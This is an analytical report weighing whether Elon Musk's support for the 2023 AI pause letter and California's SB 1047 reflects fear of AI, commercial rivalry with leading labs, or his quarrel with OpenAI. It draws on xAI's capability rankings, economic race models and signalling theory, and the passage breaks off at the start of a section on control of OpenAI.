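# Elon Musk and xAI's support for an AI pause and for California's SB 1047

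## Elon Musk, xAI and the question his position raises

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2014 and has built it commercially since 2023. In March 2023 he incorporated an AI company, xAI. Two weeks later he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, which called on all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In August 2024, after xAI had released its chatbot Grok, he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

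Why would the owner of an AI company ask for limits on AI companies? One explanation is that Musk believes AI could end in catastrophe and wants its development slowed, including his own company's. Another is that he backed limits because they would hold back the companies ahead of his, or burden them more than his own. A third is his quarrel with OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker that he helped found in 2015, left in 2018 and has since sued.

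All of these explanations can be partly true. Someone who fears AI may fear it most in the hands of people he distrusts, and may think the world would be safer if he caught up with them. The explanations lead to different predictions mainly when circumstances change. If Musk supports limits out of fear, he should keep supporting them as xAI nears the front of the field, but if his motive is rivalry, his support should fade. If he is acting on a grudge, his support should depend more on OpenAI's fortunes than on xAI's. xAI's standing at each date therefore matters a good deal.

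### Frontier models, compute and pauses

The AI models at issue are programs that companies produce by training. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well, and further training turns it into a useful assistant. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world in March 2023, but two years later Google was giving away a model, Gemma 3, that scored higher than GPT-4 in comparisons by the research organisation Epoch AI.

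Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion operations. It estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2, released in August 2024, and 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released six months later.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the largest models can set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, whereas nobody can say in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. SB 1047's duties applied to "covered models", which were broadly those that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Grok-2 was well below the compute threshold, but Grok 3 used three and a half times that amount, so xAI would not have stayed exempt for long.

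Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, yet the two score almost the same on Epoch's capability scale. GPT-5 is far more capable than Grok 3 and, on a more speculative estimate, took about a fifth of its compute. If these estimates are roughly right, xAI was using more compute in 2025 than some rivals to reach a given level of capability, and a rule with a threshold in FLOP would have applied to it sooner than to them.

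A pause is a halt in training models above a stated level, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. A company below that level can keep training until it reaches it, so a pause affects the leading companies first. A company that halts alone falls behind those that continue. A binding restraint, a limit that a law or an agreement enforces on every developer, avoids this disadvantage. A company can therefore consistently favour a binding restraint while refusing to halt alone.

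### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as a public-benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose alongside profit. He announced it on 12 July, with eleven researchers as co-founders, and unveiled Grok on 4 November. The company had dropped its public-benefit status by May 2024 and had raised more than $12 billion by the end of that year.

xAI then merged with two of Musk's other companies. On 28 March 2025 it acquired the parent company of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion net of debt. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX absorbed the combined firm in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* takes both dates from the prospectus SpaceX published before selling shares to the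 public, and adds that the second deal had closed earlier than some observers realised. By the end of March 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI.

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. It had told investors that AI accounted for 93% of the market it hoped to serve. In July it renamed its AI business SpaceXAI. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", it changed the name again to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

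Musk and xAI are separate sources of evidence about his motives. Musk personally signed the pause letter and endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X. The company's positions appear in product announcements, court papers, comments to regulators and, since 2026, securities filings, where a false statement can bring legal liability. The two can differ in tone even on commercial matters. When the company released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it said that the model outperformed comparable ones at engineering and knowledge work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk called it "an Opus-class model", a reference to rival lab Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In Epoch AI's scores, Grok 4.5 is about a point below the Opus model of February 2026 and nearly four points below the Opus model that was current when Musk wrote.

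Although Musk and the company are distinct, the company would struggle to resist him. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX, through a class of shares with extra votes. So if the company's conduct differs from what Musk says in public, a reluctant board would be a weak excuse.

According to the same filing, Anthropic had contracted to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That would come to $15 billion over a full year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, including xAI and X. By 2026 Musk's company was earning large sums from the growth of one of its main rivals, and a general slowdown in AI development could have put some of that income at risk. This complicates the competition theory. Musk still had reasons to want Anthropic to trail xAI, but unlike in 2023, he also had a financial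 reason to want it to grow.

### How far behind xAI was

Independent scores give a rough measure of xAI's position. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one scale of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress at that pace. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) maintains a different index, built from tasks meant to resemble real use. The company changes the mix of tests from time to time, and the index's points do not convert into ECI points.

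In the table, scores and gaps are in ECI points except in the last row.

| Date | xAI's best model | Leader's best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | None | GPT-4 (OpenAI), 126.2 | No model to compare |
| August 2024 | Grok-2; its December version scored 130.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), 130.0 | Unknown in August; 5.9 points in December, about 5 months |
| April 2025 | Grok 3, 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 144.6 | 5.6 points, about 5 months |
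| July 2025 | Grok 4, 146.9 | o3-pro (OpenAI), 147.5 | 0.6 points, about 2 weeks |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 162.5 | 6.3 points, about 5 months |
| December 2026, from the ranking of 27 October | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 on the Artificial Analysis index | At least 8 points on that index |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five days after Musk's Nevada filing. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year. No model since has led for even a third as long. A halt at GPT-4's level that month would have stopped OpenAI in particular, while leaving xAI, which had no model, free to build one.

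xAI's position is harder to judge in August 2024, when Musk endorsed SB 1047. Epoch has no score for the Grok-2 that users had that month. It scored a revised version from December, which roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still the leading model in August. The original may have been close to the front or some way below it. Even if it was close, it soon fell behind. Within three weeks of the endorsement, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and the top score rose by more than six points. It is fair on the whole to call xAI a trailing developer in August 2024, but the evidence that it was far behind on the day of the endorsement is weaker.

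Grok 3 narrowed the gap in some respects. It scored a point and a half higher than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, which scored 137.6. But xAI still trailed the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google.

Grok 4 nearly closed the gap in July 2025. The remaining difference of 0.6 points was well within the margin of error on either score, so nobody could say with confidence that OpenAI's best public model was better until GPT-5 came out four weeks later, on 7 August. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's best score stayed at 146.9 until February 2026, while the leaders climbed past 156. Grok 4.20 then narrowed the gap, but Grok 4.3, released two months later, scored lower than Grok 4.20. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the gap reached 10.4 points, or about nine months, and in July Musk conceded that Anthropic was ahead. As of the start of September 2026, no Grok model had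 taken first place on this index.

The two indexes give different results for August 2026. Grok 4.6 scored 61 with Artificial Analysis (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, and the firm described SpaceXAI as back at the frontier. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) had placed Grok 4.5 behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab Moonshot. Epoch's figures still show Grok 4.6 more than six points behind the leader, at about the level the leading models had reached in February, and here the margins of error do not overlap. The difference may partly reflect the weight Artificial Analysis gives to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, because Grok 4.6 was especially strong at it. xAI seems to have come much closer to the frontier than it was in June, and to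 have caught up by some measures but not all.

Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) counted SpaceX and Meta as having escaped AI's "second tier" and quoted Musk's prediction that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". SpaceX released it in September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). By then, competitors had advanced again. In the Artificial Analysis ranking of 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50 points, eight behind Claude Opus 5.5, so any Grok model in the ranking trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by at least eight points.

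## What theories of technology races predict for leaders and trailing developers

Economists and philosophers who study technology races usually consider rivals in unequal positions who each decide how fast to move and how much risk to take. Their work supports two opposing predictions about which AI companies should want limits.

Under the lock-in prediction, leaders will accept limits and trailing developers will refuse them, because a freeze keeps the leading company ahead and removes the others' chance to overtake it. A common complaint about AI regulation rests on this reasoning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

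The catch-up prediction is the reverse, that trailing developers should ask for a halt and leaders should resist one, because a halt stops the leader while the companies behind it keep moving. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate over an AI pause, treats catching up as the biggest disadvantage of a long halt. In its example, the West is on the verge of building dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the ideal pause lasts 1.9999 years. The same reasoning applies to companies, so a leader can stop for about as long as its lead before a rival catches up.

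Musk's positions contradict the lock-in prediction and fit the catch-up one. He had no AI model when he called for a halt in March 2023, and xAI was probably trailing when he endorsed SB 1047. But someone who simply feared AI would have taken the same positions, so the match is weak evidence of his motive. The kind of limit also matters, because some limits preserve a lead and others erode it.

### Racing to the precipice

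*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the first AI counts, so the losers' precautions do not change these probabilities.

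A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can base its safety level, *s*, on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance *s* that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value 1 − *e* of seeing a rival succeed. The second team has no reason to compete as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which is true whenever *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* at Δ/*e*, or chooses complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

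With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. The trailing team never wins in this version of the model, but it greatly affects the danger because the leader takes risks to stay ahead.

When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risk. With two teams and enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5 and a team with half that capability chooses 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams generally make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, safety is μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, adding a fifth team lowers everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.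 In this model, founding xAI worked against the aims of someone who feared the race, unless it made the other teams less hostile or more careful.

The model has no government in it. It predicts how much safety a team will choose for itself, and whether the team would support a law is a further question. A small extension suggests an answer. Suppose a law forces every team to choose complete safety, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.9. The payoffs change as follows:

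| Situation | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Complete safety, leader still wins | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Complete safety, each team wins half the time | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both teams gain from a law that removes the danger without changing who is ahead, but the second team gains very little because it would hate to see the leader succeed. It gains far more if the law also lets it catch up. The leader gains from either law because a race this close and hostile would probably have ended in disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.8 would already get a payoff of 0.89 without any law, so it would lose from a law that made the contest even.

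So in this extension, fear and rivalry both give a trailing team reason to support a law, and enmity makes the team care more about whether the law changes the teams' order in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is a reason to add it. A developer with one hated rival might back a law that moved the lead from that rival to Google, even if its own position stayed the same.

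In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

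The evidence is suggestive at best. The two hypotheses the researchers registered in advance, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk, both failed, and they looked at race position afterwards. In their full statistical model, the effect of position was just significant with players' first moves included (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in an AI race would affect everyone, and players in the experiment could not vote for a rule.

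### Leaders that pause and followers that race

Fudenberg and Koh deal with unequal positions more directly. In their model, two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a steady pace that is slower than racing. A disaster is possible only if the more capable firm goes beyond the level that safety research has reached, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

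They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, the trailing firm always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm could do better by acting differently. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable.

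The follower races because its progress is profitable and adds no danger. Risk depends on the more capable firm, so the follower's work doesn't make a disaster more likely until it draws level. The model doesn't include laws, but the follower would clearly benefit from a legal limit set at the leader's level, which would hold back its rival without restricting the follower for now. Both firms in the model care only about profit, so a trailing developer can want such a limit without fearing AI. A leader can also have a purely financial reason to pause, if it expects a disaster to end its profits.

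Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar split between leader and follower in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states. Each state chooses once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The researchers ask how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, for each state to prefer pausing.

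The paper's formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike, with uncertainty about the technology set at the model's low value of 0.1. The leader prefers to pause, even while its rival races, once a catastrophe is 1.35 times as bad as a safe win is good. The trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches 3.56. Between the two ratios, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, which the paper calls "Subversion". The leader has less to gain from taking a risk because it is likely to win anyway.

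Of the formal models, this one comes closest to the lock-in prediction, with a cautious leader and a follower that refuses to stop. Its actors are states, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which published the pause letter. Those affiliations don't affect the algebra, but they mean that the argument that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium comes from people with a stake in one.

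These models describe what a follower does, which may differ from what it lobbies for. A company that would keep racing while its rival paused has good reason to refuse a halt that includes itself and equally good reason to support one that stops only the leader.

### A six-month halt in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a trailing developer starts at 0 and a leader starts 12 months ahead, at 12. Both normally make one month of progress each month. The example compares three scenarios over six months: no halt, a halt on all training (a), and a halt only on training above the leader's present level (b).

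| After six months | Leader | Trailing developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 18 | 6 | 12 months |
| (a) Halt on all training | 12 | 0 | 12 months |
| (b) Halt above the leader's level | 12 | 6 | 6 months |

Under (a), both companies lose six months of progress and the gap stays at 12 months. The trailing developer may still be worse off commercially, because the leader can keep selling its better model while the trailing developer has little to sell. Under (b), the trailing developer halves the gap without breaking any rule, and a year-long halt would close it.

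The 2023 letter set its limit at the level of GPT-4, so it was a halt of type (b).

The gap need not shrink by the full six months. A leader that cannot train larger models can still have its researchers work on better methods, and it can buy chips to use when the halt ends. If that work lets it jump ahead by three months as soon as training resumes, the gap goes back up to nine months. But a trailing developer that copies methods the leader has already proved may make more than a month's progress each month. The effect of a halt also depends on whether anyone can check what the leader is training. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

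Most AI safety laws require testing, reports, audits and security rather than a halt in development, and complying with them costs money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law costs every developer $20 million a year regardless of size. That is 0.5% of revenue for a leader with $4 billion in annual revenue and 20% for a trailing developer with $100 million. A trailing developer that cares only about money should therefore oppose the law.

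That conclusion is weaker for xAI, partly because a law can exempt smaller models, and Grok-2 fell below SB 1047's threshold. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can pay when it has rich investors. A cost of $20 million could put a start-up out of business, but it is less than 0.2% of what xAI had raised by the end of 2024. It would therefore be a poor reason for xAI to oppose the law, and accepting the law would not be much of a sacrifice.

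### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how this can happen in a model with one dominant firm and a group of small competitors. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. In a hypothetical case, a rule adds $3 per unit to the small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $2. The dominant firm then makes an extra $1 on each unit, even if it sells no more than before.

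The tactic has advantages over the older one of selling at a loss to drive out a competitor, because the company backing the rule need not lose money first and its rivals need not close. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and government regulation among the possible tools, and note that a compulsory standard may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the firm behind it. They also discuss an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, mechanised ones.

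Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory mostly dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit a firm sells. The $20 million in the example above is a fixed cost, and fixed costs fall hardest on the firms that sell least. With either kind of cost, the firm suspected of raising its rivals' costs is usually a large incumbent. Applied to AI, the theory would more naturally predict that OpenAI or Google would support regulation and that xAI would be harmed by it.

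But a firm of any size may gain from a rule if it can comply more easily than its competitors. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard studied companies that supported a 2009 American bill to cap carbon emissions. The bill would have raised costs for all of them, but companies were significantly more likely to lobby for it if their competitors could expect high costs. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a mostly coal-burning utility, opposed it and threatened to move to Mexico.

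The Colorado electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004, but then found that the standard hurt its main competitors much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard. Xcel had not needed to become greener to change its position.

A safety law would give xAI an advantage if it burdened xAI less than its rivals. A compute threshold that the leaders crossed first would have done that for a while. So would a requirement that was harder on rivals for another reason, such as protection for employees who report safety problems, if xAI expected fewer such reports. Neither advantage is obvious, however, because xAI was about to train with more compute than some rivals needed for the same capability. Under this theory, Musk could therefore have had a commercial reason to support a safety law, depending on the law's details.

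Companies that support a regulation for commercial reasons are usually joined by people who support it sincerely. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bars competed with their illegal alcohol sales. Because the Baptists argued for the laws publicly, the bootleggers could profit without having to do so. Yandle thought such efforts did best when a law addressed a widespread public worry.

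A bootlegger's support for regulation doesn't make the Baptist wrong about drink, although the argument is often used to discredit regulation. The argument also doesn't show whether a particular supporter is a bootlegger or a Baptist. In Yandle's story they are different people, identifiable by their occupations, but Musk could be both at once.

### Building AI while asking for limits

Critics often call a developer hypocritical for building what it says is dangerous. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) describes people in a similar position. After a stick injured a professional ice hockey player's brain, *Newsweek* asked why others still played without helmets. One player said it was foolish, but that he went without "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Players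 thought a helmet made them slightly less effective, so each was better off without one, whatever the others did, but they were all worse off than if everyone had worn one.

An AI developer that fears the technology can reason the same way. It most wants everyone to slow down. If others won't, it would rather stay in the race, because it would lose money and influence by leaving and do little to slow the others. The worst outcome for it is stopping alone while less careful companies win. A developer with these preferences will build AI and ask the government to restrain every developer, itself included.

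By 2026, Musk's combination of building AI and warning about it was common in the industry, although in 2023 it had been more unusual for someone just entering the business. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

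Entering the race needs more justification than staying in it. Unlike the hockey players, who were already in the league, a new developer adds a competitor, which generally makes matters worse in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. To defend entering, a developer has to believe that it will be more careful than the company it displaces, or that having a frontier model will give it a say over the rules. Those beliefs may be sincere, but they also suit the developer's interests. A developer could also be underrating the effect of refusing to build. A leading lab that shut itself down might not slow the technology much, but it could persuade governments that the danger was real, partly because nobody could accuse it of seeking an advantage.

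Don Awrey, a player in the hockey story, was so shaken by the injury that he announced he would start wearing a helmet, whatever anyone said. Schelling observed that television viewers knew he didn't. Awrey may have meant what he said, but the announcement didn't change his incentives.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. For example, a frightened developer and one hoping to hinder a competitor would both say "AI is dangerous and the government should act", so the statement alone does not help to tell them apart. A costly signal is an act that only a sincere developer would find worthwhile. The sacrifice only has to be greater than an insincere developer would accept to look sincere.

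*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A signature on an open letter is very easy to fake. An endorsement of a bill is somewhat harder, since the bill might pass and bind the person who endorsed it, but one endorsement seldom decides whether a bill becomes law. As a hypothetical example, if Musk's support raised SB 1047's chances by two percentage points and the law would have cost xAI $20 million a year, the expected cost of endorsing it was $400,000 a year, which a company with billions in funding could pay for good publicity.

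The Georgetown research centre CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly in AI. A developer can make a public commitment that would damage its reputation if it backed down. It can take on costs at the start that it can't recover, for instance by building facilities to test its models. It can accept costs that are spread over time, such as those of continuing checks on how it uses its chips. Or it can spend money up front and recover some of it later if it behaves as promised, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can understand.

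Most of Musk's public support for limits is a "tying hands" signal, which works only if people punish a broken promise, and Musk's reputation has survived many abrupt changes of mind. Voluntarily halting one of xAI's own training runs would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, as would supporting a strict law that applied to xAI immediately and on the same terms as everyone else.

Even a costly signal can become unreliable over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties that also apply to companies. Behaviour under present constraints may reveal little about behaviour after a large gain in power, when the rewards for breaking a promise are greater. Intentions can also change, so a sincere promise may not last. These difficulties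 make a trailing developer's promise of restraint especially hard to assess, because the developer would be tempted to break it mainly if it got ahead.

This limits what a change of position can prove. If Musk stopped supporting limits once xAI caught up with the leaders, he might have been hiding his motives, or he might have changed his mind as his prospects improved. The expected cost of regulation can also change. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, developed a theory of how businesses move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. A company could move in the opposite direction as a rule affected it more. Consistency is still worth checking, because commercial interest can't easily explain support that continues after that interest changes.

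The table lists what each explanation of Musk's position predicts. Mixed motives would produce a mixture of these results. The explanations are easiest to tell apart when their predictions conflict, as in the summer of 2025, when Grok 4 nearly caught up with the leader.

| | Fear of AI | Wish to slow competitors | Quarrel with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Support begins before Musk has an AI company and grows as AI becomes more dangerous, whatever xAI's rank | Support is strongest while xAI trails and fades as it approaches the front | Support follows OpenAI's successes and his disputes with it |
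| **Targets** | All developers of dangerous models, including xAI | Limits that begin above xAI's level or cost its rivals more | Measures that hurt OpenAI in particular, with less interest in Google or Anthropic |
| **Cost borne** | He accepts binding rules that cost xAI money or rank, and xAI takes some expensive precautions without them | He backs a rule only if xAI expects to lose less than its rivals | He accepts losses for xAI if OpenAI loses more |
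| **Consistency** | He supports similar rules when they bind xAI, and the company's lobbying and court papers agree with him | He or xAI opposes similar rules once they bind xAI more tightly | He condemns OpenAI for conduct that he accepts from xAI or other companies |

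## Musk's warnings and his break with OpenAI, 2014 to 2022

Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014, nine years before he incorporated xAI. That August he tweeted that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as CBS News reported. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that building it was like "summoning the demon". He also said he was "increasingly inclined" to think that governments should oversee it, perhaps at the national and international level. The Cambridge research centre CSER printed the passage within days in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

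Musk had little to gain commercially from such oversight. He had been an early investor in the London AI lab DeepMind, as Manchester University's *Worries Musk* notes, but Google had bought it in January 2014. He said at MIT that he invested in AI as a way of "keeping an eye on what's going on", Silicon UK reported. Tesla was adding driver-assistance software to its cars, and strict rules on AI might have slowed that work. He had no AI lab that could have used a delay to catch up with Google.

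In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to FLI, which would publish the pause letter eight years later. FLI spent the money on grants for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The gift was a small part of Musk's fortune, but it was a bigger commitment than a tweet. It gave him no obvious advantage over anyone, because the grants did not slow any company down. Musk testified in 2026 that he had taken his fears to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

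Musk made a fuller case for regulation on 15 July 2017, almost six years before the pause letter, in a talk to the National Governors Association. He said that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation and that regulation should for once be "proactive", because waiting for a disaster would be too late. He argued that companies had to race because a competitor would crush any that held back, so a regulator should make them all pause until it was satisfied that they could safely continue. This is Schelling's argument about hockey helmets applied to AI.

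By 2017, however, Musk had something to gain. He co-chaired OpenAI, which he believed was losing to Google, and Tesla was hiring AI researchers. Two days before his talk to the governors, he met Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. According to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk "said do what we need to do" about the chips that OpenAI needed for training. Musk was asking governors to slow the whole field while encouraging his own lab to speed up. This is consistent with a fear of AI, but also with wanting to catch up with a competitor.

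When Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, he wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, which would mean since 2004 or earlier. His earliest public call for regulation on record seems to be the one at MIT, less than ten years before the endorsement, and his words there, "increasingly inclined," suggest he was still forming his view. He may have worried about AI in private long before that, but the evidence supports only about half the period of advocacy he claimed. Ten years is still long enough to show that xAI's interests did not create his concern, but the exaggeration is a good reason to rely on dated records over his recollections.

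### A counterweight to Google

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of that remark. This is only Musk's side of the conversation.

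The emails released in his lawsuits against OpenAI, many of which are collected online in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show a less dramatic beginning. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI from arriving, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

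A month later Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would make safety "a first-class requirement", with five people, including the two of them, deciding how to use its technology. He also mentioned a public letter about regulating AI. He suggested waiting until the lab was running, then presenting the letter as something the work had led him to think about, and was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Both men were content to postpone a call for limits until they had a lab, though the delay may have been sensible tactics, as a letter from people building AI might carry more weight.

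Musk became more committed that autumn. He suggested calling the lab "Freemind" to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity, "action should follow belief". He told his partners to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

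In October 2015 Musk also told Altman that the lab's governance was "critical", because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Before the lab opened, Ilya Sutskever, who was about to leave Google to lead its research, was uneasy about Musk's influence. On 21 November he texted Brockman, "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it", according to an index of trial exhibits on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

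OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Within weeks Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, warned Musk that giving powerful AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building such AI, and Musk agreed. Sharing less did not address the more basic objection, from Armstrong and colleagues' model, that an extra team usually makes a race more dangerous. Musk accepted something like this objection in July 2026, when he said that founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the group that started Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

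At the time, Musk wanted OpenAI to go faster. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he saw as its philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". He approved whatever salaries it took to recruit the best researchers, and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. By December he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because its staff felt less urgency. These messages could reflect either fear of Google or hatred of losing to it.

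### The dispute over control

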